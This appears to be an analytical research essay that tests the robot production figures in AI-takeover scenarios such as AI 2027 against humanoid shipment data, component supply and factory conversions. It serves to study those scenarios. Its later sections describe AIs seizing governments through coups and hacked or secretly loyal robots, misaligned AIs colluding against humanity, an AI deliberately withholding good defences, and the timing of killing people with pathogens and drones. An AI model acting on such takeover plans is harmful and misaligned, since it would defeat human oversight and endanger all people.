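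Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year that are precise enough for humanoids. A basic humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of each type would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought all of it. The next table shows the limit for each major part and how much its supply would have to grow for 12 million humanoids.

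| Part | Humanoids a year from current world supply | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | about 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | about 5-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | about 3-fold |
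| Servo motors | 4.5 million | nearly 3-fold |

All of these industries would have to expand at once, because a robot can't be finished if any part is missing. The real limits are lower than the table suggests, since makers of robotic arms and other machines use many of the same parts. But little public data exists for several of these parts, and the true supply of motors, screws and sensors may be larger. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are no obstacle at this scale.

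Reducer makers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. With a shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030. The 24-fold increase that AI 2027 would need is within that range, but in the scenario it happens in at most a year, while their estimate covers three. Doubling by 2028, without a shock, would support about a million humanoids a year, or 83,000 a month, which again is close to the 100,000 a month in AI 2027.

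More dexterous hands would make the supply of reducers an even tighter limit on production. The robots in AI 2027 match or exceed human dexterity in most movements, whereas Epoch's estimate is for a fairly simple humanoid. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière think hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers in each robot. In that case, 12 million humanoids would need about 70 times the current supply, although finger reducers are small and might come from different factories.

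The shortage of reducers would be smaller if the robots were a mixture of types. If a tenth of AI 2027's robots were humanoids, they would need about 2.4 times today's supply of the scarcest reducers. Four-legged robots, which Harms expects a superintelligence to favour, need fewer, so the current supply would be enough for 750,000 a year. But robotic arms also use precision reducers, as would many of the new machine tools. The shortage would disappear only if most of the million robots were vehicles or other machines with few precise joints.

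Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simpler hands. These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by past shocks, mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. In AI 2027, output reaches 12 million that year.

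### Humanoid production in 2026

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in 2025. Fortune (2026) gives Omdia's count of more than 13,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* has the same number as Epoch AI, and CGTN (2026) reports about 18,000 from the research firm IDC. The choice hardly matters here, since 12 million is about 670 to 920 times these counts.

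Production has risen a great deal since. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), or about 19,100, according to Smart Analytics Global figures reported in GDN Online (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). At that annual rate of about 64,000, AI 2027's figure is a little under 190 times current humanoid production, down from 750 times.

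Comparing the third quarter with the first half gives a doubling time of about eight months, so growth has slowed slightly, as Denain and Rivière expected. If output keeps doubling every eight or nine months, it will be 230,000 to 270,000 a year at the end of 2027, a bit above the 200,000 they assumed.

Forecasts that assume an ordinary market are far below the figures in AI 2027. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects robot shipments to exceed 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects about half a million. Omdia thinks they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. These forecasts give a sense of how many robots the industry is preparing to make, but they don't consider what a superintelligence could do.

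Few of the new humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing for 13 per cent and warehouses for 5 per cent, so about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in those six months. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but commercial use can include entertainment, such as greeting visitors at a theme park, so the two figures may describe much the same robots.

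AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 companies such as Tesla have large fleets of robots for the AIs to learn from. The biggest manufacturer, AgiBot, had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Chinese manufacturers, including AgiBot, shipped more than 97 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and manufacturers everywhere else shipped fewer than 600. As an American company, OpenBrain would start with very few humanoids unless Tesla's plans work out, though it could still learn from driverless cars and factory arms.

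### A car line that now makes robots

Tesla has begun the kind of conversion that AI 2027 describes. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the company built Model S and Model X cars in one part of its factory in Fremont, California, until the spring of 2026. Workers cleared the line in 46 days, and by October Tesla was making Optimus humanoids there on a new line with a planned capacity of a million a year. The change from the last cars to the first robots took about half a year, which is at the fast end of Epoch's range for retooling, though Tesla presumably ordered much of the machinery well before car production stopped.

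Reaching full output will take longer than the conversion did. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) quotes Musk's warning that the line needs "at least a year", perhaps a little more, to reach 20,000 robots a week. A Russian-language article, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), lists some of the reasons. Engineers still have about 10,000 parts and production details to get right, the hands remain difficult, and Chinese restrictions limit the supply of rare-earth magnets. In December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported his latest estimate, that Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla has not disclosed how many robots the line has made.

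Twenty thousand a week is about 87,000 a month. Musk often misses his schedules, but if he meets this one, a single converted car line will be making that many humanoids before AI 2027's build-up begins. This makes the scenario's smaller figure look quite reasonable. A million a month would take about a dozen such lines at full output, and even on Musk's schedule, the first line takes well over a year after its last car to get to full output.

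Tesla's plans for Fremont also raise a doubt about Epoch's estimate of floor space. Tesla used to put the capacity of its Model S and Model X lines at 100,000 cars a year, so its target of a million robots a year is ten robots for every car. At 0.09 robots per square foot, a million robots a year would need 11 million square feet, about twice the size of the entire Fremont factory. Either Tesla's target is much too high or robot plants can make far more robots per square foot than Denain and Rivière assume.

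If Tesla is right, a tenth of the American car plants could make a million robots a month, much as Todd's comparison by weight suggested. No factory has come near that. RoboFab was making 150 to 500 humanoids a year when Epoch published, less than a tenth of the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière expect from it. For now the evidence on space favours 100,000 a month, but that evidence could change within a year or two. The time needed to bring a new line to full output and the supply of reducers are better reasons to doubt the million-a-month figure.

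### What a superintelligence could change

AI 2027's writers can answer that Epoch AI's estimate covers a different case. Denain and Rivière leave out any effect of superintelligent managers and mostly set aside robots building robots, which they say would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. The gap these two effects would have to close is smaller than it first looks. Denain and Rivière's plausible range for annual production reaches 10 million humanoids three years after the shock. In the race ending, annual production reaches 12 million robots after one year, so it would have to scale up a little over three times as fast. In the slowdown ending, it would have to scale up seven to nine times as fast.

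Management by a superintelligence could plausibly save a lot of time. Tesla expects to spend a year or more at Fremont, and much of that time will go on finding faults in parts and processes. A superintelligence that could watch every station and test fixes in simulation should do this much faster. It might also design robots that need fewer reducers. Better software has already made up for simple hardware in some cases, as when the company Physical Intelligence got robots to do precise work with plain grippers.

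Suppliers would find it harder to expand quickly. To make 24 times as many reducers, manufacturers would need many more precision gear-cutting and grinding machines, and the firms that build those machines would have to expand first. Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't require clean rooms. Even so, Denain and Rivière expect component shortages to ease only after about a year.

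Robots building robots would contribute little in the first year. If output in the race ending climbs steadily from mid-2028, the average robot at the end of 2028 is two months old, so most would arrive too late to help build that year's factories. Robots could matter a great deal in 2029, when Davidson and Hadshar's yearly doubling might begin, but people and existing machines would have to do most of the work of reaching the first million robots a month.

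The commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs* who guessed at a billion humanoids a year argues that we have no real way to put an upper limit on how fast events could move after superintelligence. If so, Epoch's figures can't show that AI 2027 is wrong, but the argument doesn't support AI 2027's figure either.

On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, 100,000 humanoids a month by the end of 2028 would be fast but believable. A million robots a month by then is possible if most are vehicles or simple machines, or if a superintelligence can make the whole supply chain about three times faster. A million humanoids a month by mid-2028 would need a much larger speedup, and neither the war nor the car plants provide evidence for one.

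### The other scenarios' production figures

Robot production in L Rudolf L's story starts more slowly than it has in reality. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household humanoids in 2029, while AgiBot shipped roughly 14,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, though hardly any of those could run a household. His later figures are harder to reach. The 40 million humanoids of 2033 would need 80 times the present supply of the scarcest reducers, and his fourfold annual growth is faster than every case in Epoch's table except American tanks and synthetic rubber.

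Output could still reach 40 million humanoids in 2033 if it started from Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and roughly doubled each year. But this path begins with robots that can do most manual jobs, and the robots in L Rudolf L's scenario can't do general manual work until about 2034. Households and narrow industrial tasks would have to create a wartime level of demand before then.

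In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China makes 100 million robots a year by 2032. If they were all humanoids, production would have to double every six or seven months from 2026 to 2032, which is roughly the trend that Denain and Rivière think is probably anomalous. The supply of the scarcest reducers would have to grow 200-fold. Romeo's total includes many simpler machines, which makes it easier to reach, but his robots cost only $2,000 each, which leaves little money for precision parts. He has been more accurate about who would lead, since China's lead in humanoid shipments in early 2026 was even larger than its lead in robots in his revised notes.

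In *Android Dreams*, a Chinese company makes thousands of humanoids a week around 2030. That is easy to reconcile with IDC's forecast for that year, which comes to about 10,000 a week worldwide. The later figure of millions a week is harder to reach. If output grew as fast as American synthetic rubber production did in the Second World War, going from 10,000 to 2 million a week would take a little over three years. At the pace of American fighter plane production, it would take about five. The mid-2030s would therefore be a reasonable date for reaching millions a week if a shock on the scale of that war began around 2030.

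Aschenbrenner gives no production rate for his billions of drones, but they may be the easiest of these machines to build. Ukraine's makers of first-person-view drones started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if a shock came three years earlier. They consider 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible, limited mainly by propellers and perhaps chips. At 400 million a year, a billion drones would take two and a half years. These would be ordinary drones, though, and no manufacturer mass-produces the stealthy, mouse-sized drones that Aschenbrenner imagines being used against nuclear missiles.

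## What the robots are needed for, and how many are enough

Several of the scenarios give production figures that look too high for their dates, but a tenfold overestimate undermines a scenario's ending only if the ending needs that many machines. The table lists each scenario's figures next to what the machines do at the end. The support column shows whether each figure is derived from stated steps, based on a past case, or only asserted.

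| Scenario | Machines | Builder | Time taken | Support | Function in the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Billions of drones, millions of interceptors and robot police | A government with robot factories | Not stated | Asserted | Defeating a rival state, keeping a dictator in power |
| AI 2027, race | A million robots of many kinds a month | Human workers and robots under Agent-5 | A year from superintelligence | Anchored | Replacing workers; drones kill survivors |
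| AI 2027, slowdown | 100,000 a month, then a projected million | OpenBrain, in converted car plants | Four or five months from the first zones | 100,000 derived, the million anchored | Arming both countries, helping a coup in China |
| Clymer's U3 | No number; hidden industrial bases | U3 and human collaborators | About two years to the attack | No figure | Keeping U3 running, outgrowing governments |
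| Sable | No number; androids | Factories in a shrinking economy | Production starts about two years after training | No figure | Replacing dead workers |
| *A History of the Future* | 40 million humanoids in 2033, trillions of workers' labour by 2040 | Companies | 2029 to 2040 | Asserted | Running the economy, securing dictators |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | 240 million in China and the United States | Ordinary industry | 2024 to 2032 | Derived from chosen prices | None |
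| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | Nearly a billion in China | Chinese industry, then a superintelligence | By 2035 | Asserted | Building chip factories, overpowering the United States |
| *Android Dreams* | More robots than people | Companies, mostly Chinese | By 2045 | Asserted | Running the economy |

Robots can help an AI take over by defeating armed resistance, by holding territory afterwards, or by replacing the people whose work keeps the AI's hardware running. These functions need different machines, since an insect-sized drone can kill a soldier but can't replace an electrical transformer.

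### Fighting and holding ground

Aschenbrenner's leading state and the Chinese superintelligence in the 2032 story use machines to overpower another armed country. The number they need depends on the opponent, so very large figures make sense in both stories. Consensus-1, in AI 2027, has no such opponent, because by the time it attacks, AI is already present throughout both countries' armed forces and the two rival AIs have reached an agreement.

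Occupying territory would take more robots than most of the scenarios provide. A common rule of thumb for occupying armies is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or about 164 million for the whole world. If each robot could work all three daily shifts, 55 million might be enough. AI 2027's factories would have made roughly 35 to 65 million robots by mid-2030, but many of those are machine tools that stay in the factory. The AI in that scenario doesn't need to occupy territory, because governments and the public trust it until it kills them.

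The rule matters more for the dictators in Aschenbrenner's and L Rudolf L's work, who want to govern people rather than replace them, than for U3, which has only a few survivors to guard. At one robot for every 50 people, a country of 26 million, about the population of North Korea, would need about 520,000 robots, or fewer if they worked around the clock.

### How small a force can seize a state

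Taking control of a government requires far fewer machines than occupying a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few might total 2,000 or 3,000. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped that many humanoid robots about every two and a half weeks, though today's humanoids couldn't do a soldier's job.

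In most of the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the plotters use robots that the armed forces have already bought, rather than building their own. They can do this because the robots obey a single leader, because the developer made them secretly loyal to someone, or because the plotters hack them. The armed forces don't have to be fully automated for this to work.

A secret build-up of weapons is the exception. In one example, a company has a huge fleet of general-purpose robots, and its AI has automated its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that neutralise key officials, and thousands of small drones then patrol the capital. This plan requires industrial capacity but only a small force.

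The plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* are human: company executives, heads of state and military officers. This makes past coups a limited guide to an AI takeover. A few battalions are enough only if the rest of the army stands aside, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that plotters often achieve this by making success look inevitable. Officers who would accept a new president might well fight an AI that openly seized power for itself, so the AI would probably do better to hide behind a human leader.

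A human coup could also help an AI take over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, which could later seize power from them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's report thinks this is likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check.

A coup leaves the population alive and mostly still at work, so whoever takes over the government also gets the country's power-station operators and chip engineers. A few thousand robots might therefore be enough to take control of a country, but they would be far too few to run it after everyone had died.

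### When an AI could manage without people

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss how long it would take AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that are integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and can keep increasing their own numbers without mental or physical work from people. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would maintain the power plants, repair whatever broke, and mine quartz to make new chips.

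Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity completely. Her definition of self-sufficiency requires more than surviving for a limited time. U3's 2,000 chips might run for years on stored fuel or solar panels, but U3 wouldn't be self-sufficient until it could make more chips.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

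Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what today's humanoids lack. Cotra thinks the main problem is software, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, improving it could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

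AI 2027 agrees with Cotra on software and goes further on hardware, since its superintelligences redesign the robots' bodies within months. Lee accepts that quantity can make up for some lack of quality. He says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. He also says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, though he wanted to see progress on cost and repairs too. Humanoid shipments in 2026 have been doubling about every eight months, which counts somewhat against him, but most of those robots went to entertainment, research and data collection.

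The other disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

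Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating the work is profitable, and that later systems may learn well enough to read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the profit would be so large, since most routine work in chip plants is probably automated already. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is growing beyond what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build more plants. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on expertise may be what limits how many are built.

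Consensus-1 is better prepared than Sable to do without human workers. In AI 2027, AIs direct factory workers for about two years before the killing starts, which gives the AIs time to learn what the workers know. Sable's disease starts killing skilled workers within months, before Sable has built any androids.

Neither debater calculates how many robots would be needed. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra suggests that a future AI civilisation might need millions of bodies, only thousands of them human. Lee thinks it would need far more people than that, because the work is spread around the world. Someone has to be on site at a mine in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

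Cotra's guess allows a rough check on AI 2027. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 60 million workers, and each robot does the work of two people, the AI would need 10 to 30 million robots. With output doubling every year, the story's factories would have made 10 million by the middle of 2029 and 30 million by the spring of 2030, shortly before the attack. That is about enough for the story's ending. But the check is generous, because the AI population would be much larger by 2030, and not every machine tool or vehicle can replace two people.

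A large number of robots wouldn't guarantee self-sufficiency either. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid. An economy could build hundreds of millions of robots this way and still stop working if the people disappeared. But it would also need fewer people each year. Cotra says that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a small group who were coerced or willing to defect. Clymer's U3 relies on such a group.

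### Whether defenders would be helpless

How many fighting machines an AI needs depends on how well its other weapons work. In *My response to AI 2027*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, although he expects AI to take longer. He doubts the ending because he thinks such a clean annihilation of humanity is unlikely and that people could do a lot to protect themselves.

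Buterin's defences include air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in buildings, and wearable devices that could make and inject treatments as soon as an infection appeared. His best argument is that the industrial growth in the scenario could also produce a great deal of protective equipment. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters by then.

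In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo says that a friendly AI working with a rival company could defeat any particular weapon, including a pathogen. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and thinks an AI six months behind would probably lose. Davidson replies that a six-month gap seems manageable when physical infrastructure takes years to build. If factories are slow to expand, the leading AI can't turn a short lead into a large army, and the defenders have time to catch up.

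The defenders also need an AI that is on their side. Finnveden argues that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. This is what happens in AI 2027. Another participant, Abram Demski, adds that people would depend on these AIs for defensive technology, so the AIs could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

Davidson suggests that OpenBrain's staff could catch an AI that is holding back good defences by asking it for the 50 most promising ones and comparing its list with one from human experts. If the AI missed a very good idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubts that this would persuade enough people, because an AI could fund many impressive projects while avoiding the few that would stop it. Buterin's defences therefore seem most useful in a world with several competing AIs, at least one of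 which is trustworthy.

Kokotajlo concedes, though, that the real outcome would probably be less clean than the story, perhaps "more like a messy war", and says his team was under pressure to keep the text simple and short. A messy war would need many more machines. If one person in 10,000 survived the pathogens, about 820,000 people would be left, fewer than the number of robots built in a month. If filters and treatments saved one person in ten, 820 million would be left, or 13 to 23 for every robot the factories had ever made, and the survivors would know who had attacked them.

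### A tenth of the robots, or a three-year delay

To see how much the race ending depends on the robot figures, suppose superintelligence still arrives in December 2027 but robot production falls short or comes late. In the first case, the factories make a tenth as many robots, so output reaches only 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. In the second, output reaches the planned million a month three years late, at the end of 2031. The last row assumes that roughly 10 to 30 million robots are needed and that output doubles every year.

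| Event in the race ending | With a tenth of the robots | With a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 captures the government, 2028 | Still happens | Still happens |
| 3,000 undersea drones | About a day's output | Late, unless existing factories make them |
| Swarms of tiny drones, 2029 | Smaller swarms | Probably 2032 |
| Treaty and Consensus-1, 2029 | Still happens | Possible, but with less of an arms race to end |
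| Robots fill the zones and much of the ocean, early 2030 | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Pathogens released, mid-2030 | Possible | Possible |
| Enough robots to replace essential workers | Autumn 2031 to early 2033 | Mid-2032 to spring 2033 |

With a tenth of the robots, the political events could still happen, because they don't depend on them. In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins influence by giving good advice and trading favours, and it could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, before any of the new factories exist. An AI could also still make the pathogens, since that takes laboratories and helpers, not millions of robots. But in mid-2030 it would have only about 3.5 to 6.5 million robots, too few to replace the people it was about to kill.

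It would therefore have a good reason to wait. Agent-5 already puts certainty before speed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that if it started settling space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach. An AI that reasoned like this would probably delay the killing by up to three years. The two cases give similar dates because an economy that doubles every year takes a little over three years to grow tenfold.

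The delay would save people only if they could make use of it. The AI Futures Project thinks humans lose their last plausible chance of control before the robot build-up starts, in which case the extra years would not change the outcome. But someone who finds Davidson's test or Buterin's filters promising would value those years highly, because people would still be running the mines and power stations and could refuse to work if they discovered the takeover plan. Kokotajlo himself agrees that longer timelines would leave more room to develop and install defences.

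Cuts to robot output matter even less in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 already describes the robot army as much smaller than human armies. The two AIs base their deal on which side is more powerful, and the Chinese coup depends mainly on DeepCent-2's sabotage. The cuts mainly undermine the claim that robots become commonplace in 2029. A tenth of the projected output would supply only about 3 million robots by the end of that year, or about one for every 2,500 people.

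If superintelligence arrived later, robot makers would have more time to expand first. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, over a year later than in the AI 2027 scenario.

### Convenience or estimate

A sceptic would say the AI Futures Project chose its robot figures to suit the plot. An AI that kills everyone in 2030 has to be able to live without people, so the story needs a vast number of robots quickly. The project does not explain the jump from 100,000 robots a month to a million, and the "sufficient number of robots" in AI 2027's summary could mean whatever number the attack requires. The strongest sign is that the robots run out of room in 2030, just when the plot needs a motive for the killing, although at the stated growth rate they would still have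 plenty.

In AI 2027, the AI waits two and a half years for industry to catch up because the team took its dependence on people seriously. If they had wanted only a convenient route to extinction, the AI could have struck in 2028 with a pathogen and a few human helpers, much as U3 does. They looked for a historical precedent, called their fivefold speedup a guess and chose an output far below what other people reached by similar reasoning. Alexander discusses factory construction times and regulation as possible bottlenecks in Astral Codex Ten, so the team had considered the obvious objections.

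The team's later work also supports this reading. Rodriguez and Cox describe its *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Even in that plan, GDP might double every year, so the team evidently believes in very fast growth even when the scenario doesn't need it to make a robot takeover possible. That doesn't show the belief is accurate, but Binder's later calculation from industry accounts gave a similar doubling time.

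The case for a reasoned estimate is strongest for the yearly doubling. It is reasonably good for production reaching a million robots a month within a few years of superintelligence, but much weaker for reaching that rate by mid-2028. The sceptical reading is more convincing for the robots that fill the ocean by 2030, because that part of the story contradicts the authors' own estimate of growth.
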